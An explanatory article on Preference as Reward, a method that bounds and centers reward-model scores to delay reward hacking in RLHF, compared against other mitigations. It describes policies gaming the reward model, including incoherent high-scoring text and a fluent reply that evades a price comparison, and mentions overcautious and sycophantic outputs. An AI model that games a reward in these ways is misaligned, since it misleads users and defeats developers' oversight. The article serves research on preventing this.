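# Preference as Reward: bounding the reward signal to limit reward hacking in RLHF

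## What problem is Preference as Reward meant to solve?

Preference as Reward (PAR) is a technique for training language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a language model learns from scores that a second network, the reward model, gives to its responses. These scores only approximate human judgment. When training pushes them up for long enough, the language model often starts to produce responses that score higher without being better, which researchers call reward hacking. PAR rescales the score before the language model trains on it, so that further increases in an already high score add almost nothing to the reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced PAR in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*.

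### How RLHF trains a model

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, which is different from answering requests. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model to reproduce good answers. Fu and colleagues used datasets of paired responses, with one response in each pair labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and fine-tuned on the chosen ones for two passes. They then trained one copy of the resulting model further and kept a frozen copy, called the reference model, for comparison.

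Going beyond imitation requires some signal of quality. Arithmetic can be checked automatically and code can be run against tests, but many requests have no such test. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of an online textbook on the subject, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader may well prefer one of them, but there is no correct one. Annotators (people, or in some datasets another AI model) can still compare the two. The reward model learns from many such comparisons to give the preferred response the higher score, and it can then score responses that no annotator has seen.

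Fu and colleagues built their reward model from the same base model as the language model, replacing the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a single number. On test pairs, the reward model agreed with the dataset's labels about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the score is a rough guide even on ordinary responses, before any training has exploited its weaknesses.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model is called the *policy*. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The raw score is called the *proxy reward* because it stands in for the quality developers want.

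### What a score means

Reward models of this kind rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write r(y) for the score of a response y and r(y') for the score of another response to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the probability that an annotator prefers y:

P(y preferred to y') = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y')), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

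The sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 0.73, and a three-point lead raises it to 0.95. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to raise the probability the formula assigns to the annotators' choices.

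The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt leaves each probability unchanged, so both sets of scores fit the training data equally well. The added constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. A recipe that scores 4 is therefore not necessarily better than a legal opinion that scores 2. Fu and colleagues identify this as a practical problem with raw scores, since some prompts get high scores from the reward model regardless of the quality of the response. A score is informative when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

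The formula also sets no upper limit on r. When a policy trains on the raw score, each additional point adds the same amount of reward, however high the score already is.

### How PPO uses the score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and PPO assigns a reward to each token. If π(token) is the probability that the policy gave to the token it wrote, and π_ref(token) the probability that the reference model would have given to the same token, the reward at each position is

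−η · log( π(token) / π_ref(token) ),

and at the last token PPO adds the term that comes from the reward model. In plain RLHF that term is the proxy reward itself; under PAR it is the rescaled score.

The expression with the logarithm is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It penalizes the policy for drifting away from the reference model, and the coefficient η sets the strength of the penalty. In one set of experiments, Fu and colleagues set η to 0.005. If the policy then gives a token a probability of 0.4 where the reference model gave it 0.1, the ratio is 4, its logarithm is about 1.39, and the penalty is roughly 0.007. A response of 200 such tokens would lose about 1.4 points, which a high enough proxy reward outweighs. Laidlaw and colleagues note in *Correlated Proxies* (2025) that applying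 such a penalty is the current practice in RLHF for preventing reward hacking. A larger η holds the policy closer to its starting point but leaves it less room to improve.

PPO next has to assign credit for a good final score to individual tokens. For each token, it computes the *return*, the sum of all rewards from that token to the end, with later rewards slightly discounted. The discount factor in these experiments is 0.999 per token, so a reward 200 tokens away still counts for about 82% of its value. Since the reward model's score is added only at the end, the return partway through a response is mostly that score, minus the remaining KL penalties.

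A second network, the *critic*, takes the prompt and the text so far and predicts the return. It is trained to minimize the squared difference between its predictions and the actual returns. PPO uses these predictions as a baseline, making the tokens in a response more likely when the return is higher than predicted and less likely when it is lower. The difference between the return and the prediction, called the advantage, determines how strongly PPO adjusts those tokens' probabilities. Without this baseline, PPO would treat a mediocre response as a success if responses to that prompt always score high.

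"Proximal" refers to a limit on each update. Once the policy's probability for a token has moved more than 20% from its value before the update, in the direction the advantage favors, PPO stops rewarding further movement. This keeps each update small, but over thousands of updates the policy still moves toward whatever earns more reward.

### Reward hacking

Fu and colleagues define reward hacking as a policy optimizing for higher reward-model scores without improving its actual performance. They connect it to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. A reward model scores some responses too highly because it has learned to reward features that merely correlated with quality in its training pairs, such as length or a confident tone. Reinforcement learning favors high-scoring responses whether or not they deserve their scores. As the policy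 improves, real gains in quality become harder to find, and the reward model's errors account for more of the remaining possible increase in score.

Reward hacking is older than language models. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a simulated cyclist that earned reward for staying upright and for moving toward a goal, with no penalty for moving away from it. The cyclist learned to ride in circles. The loophole was in a rule that a person had written and could read. A reward model is a large network with no such rule to inspect, so developers usually discover its loopholes by watching a policy exploit them.

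*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, is the standard quantitative study of the effect. Because human judgments of quality are expensive, they used one reward model as a "gold standard" in place of human judges and trained separate proxy reward models on its judgments. They then optimized against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and later fell, so further optimization made the responses worse by the standard the proxy was supposed to imitate. The setup is synthetic, and the gold-standard model is only a substitute for human judgment, but experimenters can see the true score at every point, which ordinary RLHF does not allow.

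Fu and colleagues look for the same split between two curves: the proxy reward on test prompts and the *win rate*, the share of those prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to the reference model's. The judge is usually another language model, so the win rate is also an approximation, but the policy does not train against it. When the policy hacks the reward, the proxy reward rises while the win rate stalls or drops. In several of their runs with the unshaped score, a full collapse followed.

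Preference as Reward includes two responses that illustrate what the numbers mean, both from policies trained with ordinary PPO, without PAR. One prompt asks for help with a slide presentation on VLSI (very-large-scale integration, the making of dense computer chips) in aerospace and defense, with an introduction slide, an overview slide and anything else worth including. The policy's reply begins "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads" and goes on to mention nebulae, celestial gardens and a holographic compass. It contains no slides and hardly a meaningful sentence. Using words loosely related to the topic, along with many ornamental ones, had apparently become a way to earn reward.

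The other prompt asks the policy to compare the prices of a trip to the Caribbean and a trip to Las Vegas. The policy agrees cheerfully, calls the Caribbean a wonderful choice, and describes clear water, snorkeling, spas and horseback riding, but never compares the prices. For anyone running such a system, this reply is more worrying than the aerospace one, which is clearly unusable. The Caribbean reply is fluent and friendly, and every sentence could appear in a good answer, so a hurried reader might approve it. Fu and colleagues offer the two replies as representative of three patterns they saw: high-scoring words in incoherent text, excessive length, and text on the right topic that misses the request. They do not count how often each pattern occurred.

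*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao et al., 2025) lists policies that copy a style without producing meaningful content and policies that become overly cautious as other forms of reward hacking. It also uses the field's other name for the problem, reward over-optimization.

Researchers have worked for years to fix the flaws in reward models, with partial success. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and found that problems with length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and overconfidence persist. It also found two new problems, a bias toward the style of particular models and a sensitivity to the order of answers. Developers who use RLHF are therefore still training against a score they know is faulty in places. PAR leaves the reward model as it is and limits how much the policy can gain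 from a very high score.

### The paper and its versions

Jiayi Fu and Xuandong Zhao contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Chengyuan Yao, Heng Wang, Qi Han and Yanghua Xiao. The group's affiliations are Fudan University in Shanghai, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Chinese AI company StepFun, where Fu did the work as an intern. They posted the first version in February 2025 and had posted a ninth by November 11, 2026.

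The paper's argument for the method changed between versions, which matters for anyone who learns about it second-hand. Versions 1 and 2, both from February 2025, state three principles for a good reward signal. It should be bounded, grow quickly at first and then level off, and depend on the *centered reward*, which is the proxy reward minus the score of the reference model's response to the same prompt. From version 3, of June 2025, the paper states only the first two principles, although PAR is still the sigmoid of the centered reward.

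The website of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* with the later kind of abstract, which gives two principles and specifies that the reward should have an *upper* bound. The bound is on that side because a policy exploits a reward model by scoring too high. This abstract reports tests on two base models, Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B, while version 9 covers four, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

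Version 9 also describes more exactly the practical problem that PAR is meant to ease. A developer can already avoid the worst of reward hacking by stopping training in time, but the proxy reward keeps rising past the right moment, so finding that moment takes repeated outside evaluation of saved copies of the policy. Fu and colleagues now say PAR's main advantage is that it keeps the win rate high over a longer stretch of training, so the exact stopping point matters less.

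## How does the method work, and why should it help?

PAR changes one step of the PPO loop: what happens to the reward model's score before it becomes the reward at the last token. For each prompt, Fu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Sample a response from the policy and score it with the reward model. Call the score r.
2. If the response exceeds a length limit, subtract a penalty from r in proportion to the excess.
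3. Sample M responses to the same prompt from the reference model and score each of them.
4. Subtract each reference score from r, apply the sigmoid to each difference, and average the M results.
5. Use that average as the reward at the last token, alongside the KL penalty, and continue with PPO as usual.

As a formula, with r_ref(m) for the score of reference response number m:

r_RL = (1/M) · [ sigmoid(r − r_ref(1)) + … + sigmoid(r − r_ref(M)) ]

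The default M is ten. The reference model and the reward model stay fixed during training, so a developer can compute the reference scores once, before training starts.

Suppose the only reference response scores 1. The table shows the reward for policy responses that score 1, 3 and 7. The slope is how fast the reward grows with the score at that point, and it equals sigmoid(z) · (1 − sigmoid(z)).

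| Score r | Centered reward z | PAR reward | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 |

When the raw score is the reward, going from a score of 3 to 7 raises the reward twice as much as going from 1 to 3. Under PAR, it raises the reward less than a third as much (0.12 against 0.38). A small increase in score at z = 6 adds about a hundredth of the reward it would add at z = 0.

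With several references, the method applies the sigmoid to each score difference and then averages the results. If two reference responses score −1 and 3 and the policy's response scores 3, the two sigmoids are 0.98 and 0.50, and the reward is 0.74. Averaging the reference scores first would give z = 2 and a reward of 0.88, obscuring that one reference response was just as good as the policy's.

The length penalty is applied before the sigmoid, so it has less effect on the reward at high scores. In an early version of the paper, Fu and colleagues subtracted 0.01 points for every token beyond 300, so a 400-token response loses one point. Losing that point lowers the PAR reward from 0.50 to 0.27 at z = 0, but only from 0.998 to 0.993 at z = 6. A response with a very high score can therefore run long without losing much reward, although it also gains almost nothing if the extra length raises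 its score.

### The reward is a probability

The reward model was trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that one response is preferred to another as the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. PAR applies the same formula to the policy's response and a reference response, so its reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the policy's response is preferred, hence the name Preference as Reward. Averaged over many reference responses, the reward estimates how often the policy's response would be preferred to a new one from the reference model.

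PAR's reward is close to what the win rate measures, with the reward model in place of the outside judge. A win rate counts wins and ignores margins, and PAR nearly does the same, whereas the raw score rewards margins without limit. Even with a perfect reward model, then, training on PAR would optimize the metric that Fu and colleagues use to evaluate it more directly than training on the raw score would.

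The estimate is only as good as the reward model and depends on the scale of its scores. If an overconfident reward model spreads its scores twice as widely as it should, a true z of 2 becomes 4, the reward becomes 0.98 instead of 0.88, and the curve flattens too early.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a general objective in which the policy maximizes the average of Ψ(P) minus a KL penalty, where P is the probability that its response beats a comparison response and Ψ is a non-decreasing function. In ordinary RLHF, Ψ is the inverse sigmoid (the log-odds), which turns the probability back into a difference in scores. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses the probability unchanged. PAR's reward does the same, with P coming from the reward model.

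The choice of Ψ matters most near certainty. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 88% adds about two points of log-odds, and so does raising it from 98.2% to 99.8%. As the probability approaches 1, the log-odds grow without limit and can overwhelm any fixed KL penalty. A similar worry motivated IPO. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), which presents a different method from PAR despite its title, IPO's proponents argued that DPO overfits when preferences are nearly deterministic and in effect ignores the KL term. But *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes IPO as a response to overfitting in methods that rely on parametric preference models such as Bradley–Terry, and PAR still gets its probabilities from such a model, so the parallel is only partial.

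### The reasons for the shape

Fu and colleagues' first design principle is that the reward should be bounded. They hypothesize that large rewards give the critic large, variable targets that are hard to fit with a squared-error loss. A poorly fitted critic would then give unreliable advantages, causing PPO to change the policy too aggressively. In support, they point to training curves in which the critic's loss is steadier under PAR.

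PAR's sigmoid keeps the reward from exceeding 1, which limits how far the critic's training targets can rise. When a policy trained on raw scores keeps raising its proxy reward, its returns keep rising too, so the critic has to keep adjusting its predictions. Under PAR, the targets nearly stop changing once most responses score well above the reference. Dividing every score by ten would also make the targets smaller, but it would not stop them from rising.

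The other principle is that the reward should grow quickly at first and then level off. Fu and colleagues describe low-scoring responses as relatively safe to improve and high-scoring ones as more prone to reward hacking, so they want most of the learning to happen while the score is still fairly reliable. The sigmoid levels off only gradually. In one of their checks, the preference implied by the reward model stopped tracking the judge's win rate once it passed about 0.8. At that point the sigmoid's slope is still 0.16, almost two thirds of its maximum, and it falls to 0.05 when the preference reaches 0.95. PAR therefore keeps rewarding higher scores somewhat past the point where they become unreliable, and a steeper curve would level off sooner.

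Centering starts training where the sigmoid is steepest. The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so its responses score about the same as the reference responses and z is near 0. Centering also removes the arbitrary constant that a reward model can add to every score for a given prompt. Without centering, a prompt whose responses all score around 6 would have its scores on the flat part of the curve from the first step, and the policy would learn almost nothing from it. Another prompt, with scores around 0, would get about a hundred times the slope, even if the two prompts differed only in that constant.

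The sigmoid also flattens below zero. Its slope at z = −6 is 0.0025, the same as at z = 6, so if a policy scored far below the reference model, small improvements would barely increase its reward. Neither principle requires this lower flattening, but it matters little as long as z starts near zero and rises during training.

### The variance theorems

Fu and colleagues support the argument about the critic with a theorem. If every per-token reward lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ is below 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². The theorem is correct, but the bound is too loose to explain anything. At the γ of 0.999 in version 9, it allows a variance of 1,000,000. Version 3 lists a γ of 1.0, so the theorem does not apply there.

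The theorem's bound is loose because it allows a large reward at every token, while PAR adds its reward only at the last one. A reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, which occurs when half the values are 0 and half are 1. Discounting only reduces this variance, though the KL penalties add some. Raw scores that range from 0 to 8 can have a variance of up to 16. The simple bound for rewards between 0 and 1 supports the first principle much better than the theorem does.

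A second theorem concerned the policy gradient, the noisy estimate that PPO and related algorithms make from sampled responses of how to adjust the policy's parameters. In version 3, Fu and colleagues claimed that the sigmoid minimizes the variance of this estimate, but a simple counterexample disproves the claim. The comparison depends on the average squared reward, which is about 0.293 for sigmoid(z) and 0.264 for sigmoid(z/2) if z follows a standard normal distribution. The second function is a flatter sigmoid that also rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at zero. Flattening it further lowers the average toward 0.25, the value for a constant reward of 0.5, but a policy can learn nothing from a constant reward, so lower variance is not useful in itself if the signal shrinks along with the noise.

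Version 5 replaced this with a theorem that is true but proves less. It compares the sigmoid only with reward signals whose average, for each pair of responses, equals sigmoid(z), such as a weighted coin flip that gives 1 with probability sigmoid(z) and 0 otherwise. At z = 2, PAR always gives 0.88, while the coin flip gives 1 88% of the time and adds a variance of about 0.105. Removing the coin flip obviously reduces the noise. But the theorem doesn't show whether PAR is better than the raw score, a clipped score or a flatter sigmoid, because these all have different averages. Version 9 drops it. The case for this particular curve therefore rests on the design principles and on how well PAR works in practice.

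### What changes when the order does not

The sigmoid is an increasing function, so with the same references, PAR ranks the responses to a prompt in the same order as their raw scores. Suppose the reference response to the Caribbean prompt scores 1, a reply that compares the prices scores 2, and the cheerful reply that never mentions them scores 3. PAR gives the useful reply 0.73 and the evasive one 0.88. If a hack has the highest raw score, it also gets the highest PAR reward, because the transformation has no way to correct the ranking.

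PAR changes how strongly the policy is drawn toward that response, and the KL penalty is one of the forces opposing that pull. With η at 0.005, a one-point gain in raw score can offset 200 units of drift, measured as the sum of log(π/π_ref) over the tokens of a response. Under PAR, a small gain in raw score offsets drift at a rate of 50 units per point at z = 0, 21 at z = 2 and about half a unit at z = 6. The 200-token response in the earlier example lost 1.4 points to the penalty, and under PAR no score could make up for that loss because the whole range of the reward is one point.

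The same η therefore restrains training much more under PAR than with the raw score, even at the start. This complicates comparisons at a fixed η, since some of PAR's benefit could come from the stronger restraint alone. But raising η with the raw score would not reproduce PAR exactly, because it would hold back early and late improvements equally, whereas PAR holds back late ones far more.

If KL-regularized training ran all the way to the optimum, and ignoring discounting, the policy would give each response its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(reward/η), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Take two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, one at z = 6 and one at z = 8. With the raw score and η = 0.005, the optimal policy would favor the higher one by a factor of e^400 and almost never produce the other. Under PAR the factor is about 1.5.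 Between z = 2 and z = 6, however, the factor under PAR is still about 14 billion. A fully trained policy would therefore be nearly indifferent among very high scores, but it would still strongly favor moderately high scores over lower ones, including a hack at z = 6. Real training stops long before this optimum, which is one reason PAR can delay reward hacking without ruling it out.

PAR also changes how gains on one prompt trade off against losses on another. The same parameters produce the responses to every prompt, so an update that helps on one may hurt on another. For example, if two prompts each have a reference score of 1, an update might raise the policy's score on the first from 7 to 11 and lower it on the second from 3 to 0. The total raw score rises by 1, but the total PAR reward falls by 0.61 because the gain on the first prompt adds only 0.002. Ordinary RLHF would therefore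 encourage this update and PAR would discourage it, even though both rank the responses to each prompt in the same order. This protects against reward hacking if the hacking consists of extreme scores on some prompts at the expense of ordinary competence on others.

### Why GRPO weakens the effect

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does not use a critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Fu and colleagues found that PAR makes less difference under GRPO than under PPO, and they take this as support for their view that much of the benefit comes from a more stable critic. Another possible explanation is that this normalization partly undoes the saturation, and their experiments do not separate the two.

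Take a group of five, the size they list for GRPO, with centered scores from 4 to 8:

| Centered score | PAR reward | Advantage with PAR | Advantage with the raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9820 | −1.88 | −1.41 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | −0.15 | −0.71 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | +0.49 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.9991 | +0.73 | +0.71 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | +0.82 | +1.41 |

The sigmoid has squeezed a four-point range into less than 0.02. But the standard deviation of these rewards is only about 0.0065, and dividing by it stretches them out again, to advantages from about −1.9 to +0.8. Scores of 6 to 10 would give almost the same advantages. At high scores, each extra point shrinks the reward's distance from 1 by a factor of about e, so raising every score by two points shrinks all the gaps between rewards in nearly the same proportion, and the division cancels the change. The policy therefore keeps getting a full-strength signal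 to raise its scores, however high they already are.

Some of the sigmoid's effect survives GRPO's normalization. After normalization, the response scoring 8 leads the one scoring 7 by only 0.09, compared with 0.71 for the raw score, so training pushes the policy away from the worst response in the group more than toward the best. In an early version of their paper, Fu and colleagues noted that GRPO's normalization completely cancels any linear rescaling of the reward. PAR is not linear, so its curvature within the group remains, but normalization undoes the overall shrinking of the reward.

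The position of the KL penalty also matters. In PPO, the penalty is part of the reward, so it gains influence when the score's contribution flattens out. Fu and colleagues' version of GRPO subtracts the penalty separately, after normalization has returned the advantages to their usual size, so saturation doesn't increase its influence. Their PPO also normalizes advantages, but across a batch and with the KL penalties already included. Prompts on which the policy has little left to gain therefore keep small advantages compared with those on which it still has much to learn.

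## How does it compare with other ways of limiting reward hacking?

Developers can limit reward hacking by transforming the score before training on it, by building a better reward model, or by changing how the policy learns from the reward. Other transformations of the score would replace PAR in the PPO loop, but a better reward model or a different training rule can be combined with it. Fu and colleagues also say this, but they used untransformed scores when they trained with improved reward models, so their experiments do not show what PAR would add.

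### Changing the score

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived PAR's closest relative, the log-sigmoid transformation. They wanted the policy to write what the reference model would write if it produced only good responses. By Bayes' rule, that means multiplying each response's probability under the reference model by the probability that the response is good, then rescaling. Training with a KL penalty, run to its optimum, multiplies the same reference probabilities by e^(reward/η). With η = 1, the two match if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. (Other values of η raise that probability to the power 1/η.)

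Wang, Nagpal and colleagues count a response as "good" if an annotator would prefer it to a chosen reference response. PAR uses the probability of that preference, sigmoid(z), as its reward, and the log-sigmoid transformation uses the logarithm of that probability, log(sigmoid(z)).

The logarithm is useful when a developer has several reward models, say one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. If the two judgments of a response are independent, the probability that it is good in both respects is the product of the two probabilities, and adding their logarithms ranks responses by this product. For example, a response with a probability of 0.9 on each count has the same total raw score as one with 0.45 for helpfulness and 0.99 for harmlessness, but the products are 0.81 and 0.45, so the log-sigmoid favors the balanced response. Adding two PAR rewards would favor it too, but would also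 favor a response with 0.99 and 0.05 over one with 0.5 on both counts, although the first has a 5% chance of being good in both respects and the second has 25%.

With a single reward model, the two transformations are almost identical at high scores:

| Centered reward z | PAR reward | PAR slope | Log-sigmoid reward | Log-sigmoid slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.0177 | −4.02 | 0.982 |
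| 0 | 0.500 | 0.2500 | −0.69 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.1050 | −0.13 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.0177 | −0.02 | 0.0180 |

Below the reference, PAR flattens out toward 0, while the log-sigmoid becomes nearly a straight line with no lower limit. Training with the log-sigmoid therefore strongly rewards improving the policy's worst responses, which Wang, Nagpal and colleagues count as an advantage.

They also set the reference point higher. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the fine-tuned model and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the scores, about one standard deviation above the average. For harmlessness, the reference was a variation on "I can't answer that." They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO at many strengths of the KL penalty. At every distance from the starting model, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw score,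 according to both a larger reward model and a PaLM 2 judge. The policies also relied less on the known shortcuts of formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

When Fu and colleagues trained policies with each transformation, however, the win rate fell under the log-sigmoid but not under PAR. Both curves flatten at high scores, so the flattening can't explain the difference. The log-sigmoid even satisfies PAR's two design principles as the ICML abstract words them, because it has an upper bound and levels off gradually. One remaining explanation is that the log-sigmoid, unlike PAR, has no lower bound, so a few very bad responses can give the critic large negative targets. This fits Fu and colleagues' hypothesis about squared-error loss.

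The log-sigmoid's higher reference point is another possible explanation. If reference scores have a standard deviation of one point, the log-sigmoid's slope is still 0.049 for a response four points above the average, compared with 0.018 for PAR with an average reference response. The KL penalty may also matter. At the start of training, the typical slope would be about 0.74 for the log-sigmoid and 0.25 for PAR, so the same η would restrain the log-sigmoid policy only a third as much. Giving both transformations the same references and tuning η for each would help separate these explanations, but Fu and colleagues did not do that.

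A simpler alternative is to center the score without bounding it. As Fu and colleagues describe it, the contrastive reward that Wei Shen and colleagues proposed in 2024 is the policy's score minus the average score of several reference responses. Centering can make training less noisy, but the slope stays at 1 everywhere. The optimum of KL-regularized training doesn't change either, because subtracting the same amount from the score of every response to a prompt cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled. On the helpfulness task, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that centering without the log-sigmoid performed the same as raw scores, and the log-sigmoid without centering did worse. The benefit came from combining the two, as PAR also does.

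The simplest way to bound a reward is a hard cap, which leaves scores unchanged up to a limit and treats all higher scores as equal. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares caps with sigmoids. It models alignment as a Stackelberg game, in which the first player commits to a reward between 0 and a limit B, and the language model then maximizes that reward minus a KL penalty.

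A reward can serve the user better when it differs from the user's true preferences. Suppose a model gives a slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values the answers at 1 and 2. With those values as rewards and a penalty coefficient of 1, the neutral answer's share rises only to 23%. With rewards of 0 and 3, it rises to 69%. The best bounded reward is provably a step, with 0 for responses below a threshold and B for those above. The threshold equals the average value of the resulting policy's responses, so it lies above the reference model's average.

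The proof assumes that the learned score is the user's true utility, an assumption that fails in reward hacking. Only the limit B guards against errors in the score. A step function is very sensitive to small errors near the threshold, so the method replaces it in practice with B · sigmoid(α(r − threshold)), where α sets the steepness. PAR with one reference response is the case where B = α = 1 and the threshold is that response's score.

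*Preference as Reward* tested these rewards on methods that steer a model while it writes, without training it. ARGS (reward-guided search) scores candidate words directly, and controlled decoding uses a network that predicts the eventual score. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-8B on prompts from Reddit.

| Reward used for steering | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.95 | 2.95 |
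| Raw score | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Hard cap | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Sigmoid centered on the sample mean | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Sigmoid with the computed threshold | 3.40 | 3.37 |

The cap reduced hacking but erased the differences between acceptable and excellent responses, and under controlled decoding it lost nearly all the gain from steering. The mean-centered sigmoid did somewhat better and is similar to PAR, except that PAR averages the sigmoids rather than the reference scores. The higher threshold did better still, which suggests that PAR's reference point may be too low. But these averages come from the same reward model that guided the writing, so they are weak evidence of real quality. The test also had no critic, so it could not measure any benefit from stabilizing one.

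This is the closest thing to an outside test of PAR. A limited search found no paper from another group that reproduces the method or uses it as a baseline.

### Changing the reward model

A better reward model can correct the ranking when a bad response outscores a good one, which PAR cannot do. Fu and colleagues compared PAR with two methods from 2024 that try to improve the reward model. WARM, by Alexandre Ramé and colleagues, averages the weights of several reward models into one. Fu and colleagues trained five, with different random seeds and learning rates. Averaging can cancel mistakes peculiar to one model, but a bias that all five learned from the same data is likely to survive. ODIN, by Lichang Chen and colleagues, trains one output to capture length and another to capture quality, then discards the length output. It targets only length bias, and in Fu and colleagues' comparison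 the policy still hacked the quality score.

More recent methods try to remove irrelevant features without naming them in advance. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each response into a short list of numbers before scoring it. Training favors compressed versions that predict annotators' choices and penalizes them for retaining other information about the text. Ideally, a feature such as a confident tone remains only if it helps predict preferences. However, features that predict preferences in the training data, as length often does, can still affect the score.

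The compressed version can also be used to detect hacking. Across four language models, responses that GPT-4 labeled as hacked lay far from the fine-tuned model's ordinary responses in this compressed space. Miao, Ding and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty proportional to that distance from the reward. On helpfulness prompts with Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy to one trained with a standard reward model in 58.5% of comparisons and preferred the standard one in 13.9%. Against WARM, the figures were 61.1% and 12.3%.

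InfoRM's better scores did not remove the need for a penalty during training. With Qwen2.5-7B on harmlessness prompts, InfoRM alone won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8% against a standard reward model with a KL penalty. With the distance penalty added, it won 33.9% and lost 27.1%. A developer who combined that penalty with PAR could apply it inside the sigmoid, where its effect would shrink at high scores, as happens with PAR's length penalty, or outside, where it would keep its full effect while the reward from the score leveled off. Applying it outside seems preferable if hacked responses have high scores.

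*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds the score from many separate factors. Each response activates some of them, and each factor has a weight shared across all responses. The score is the sum of each factor's activation times its weight. Activations and weights can't be negative, and the training objective favors solutions in which most of them are close to zero, so a factor that misleads the model can end up with almost no weight.

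One test for length bias used pairs in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted. A standard reward model picked the better response 33.6% of the time, well below chance, and its scores had a correlation of 0.488 with length. The new model's scores had a correlation of 0.123.

After PPO training with such a reward model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct beat its original version on 49.9% of prompts from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and lost on 22.4%, as judged by GPT-4.1. Two human experts also compared 50 pairs. On average, they gave the trained model 51% wins and 31% losses, though one recorded losses on 42% of pairs and the other on 20%. Because the opponent was the model before PPO, these results show that training helped, but not how much hacking the new reward model prevented.

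*One Bias After Another*, presented at ICML 2026, uses mechanistic reward shaping. Despite its name, this method modifies the inside of a trained reward model instead of transforming its output. It needs few labeled examples and reduces simple biases that come from spurious correlations without making the scores worse overall. The developer has to know which bias to target, whereas PAR reduces the reward gained from any very high score, whatever produced it, so the two methods complement each other.

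All these reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, so PAR could work with any of them, although a different spread of scores would change how soon the sigmoid flattens.

### Changing the optimization

PAR already works alongside a KL penalty, and each compensates for a weakness of the other. Fu and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showing that the penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more likely than under a normal distribution.

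Suppose the reference model writes a kind of nonsense once in a billion responses, and the reward model gives it 10,000 points and everything else 0. A policy that writes the nonsense 1% of the time gains 100 points on average. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.15, so the KL penalty is less than a thousandth of a point at η = 0.005. If the nonsense were a thousand times rarer under the reference model, the divergence would rise by only 0.07. So if scores rise fast enough as responses get rarer, a policy can collect a huge average reward while staying very close to the reference model.

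A bounded reward prevents this. Under PAR, the nonsense earns at most 1. If everything else earns 0.5, writing it 1% of the time adds at most 0.005 to the average, so a moderate KL penalty can suppress it. At η = 0.05, the optimal policy would write the nonsense about once in 45,000 responses, but would still multiply the likelihood of a response at z = 2, relative to an average one, by about 2,000. No practical η would do both with the raw score.

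But the bound does not make up for a weak penalty. At Fu and colleagues' η of 0.005, the optimal policy would write almost nothing but the nonsense, even under PAR. The bound also does little to prevent common flaws. If the reference model produced a hack once in a thousand responses, the optimal policy at η = 0.05 would produce it about 96% of the time. Excessive length and evasive answers are more likely to be common flaws like this than one-in-a-billion accidents.

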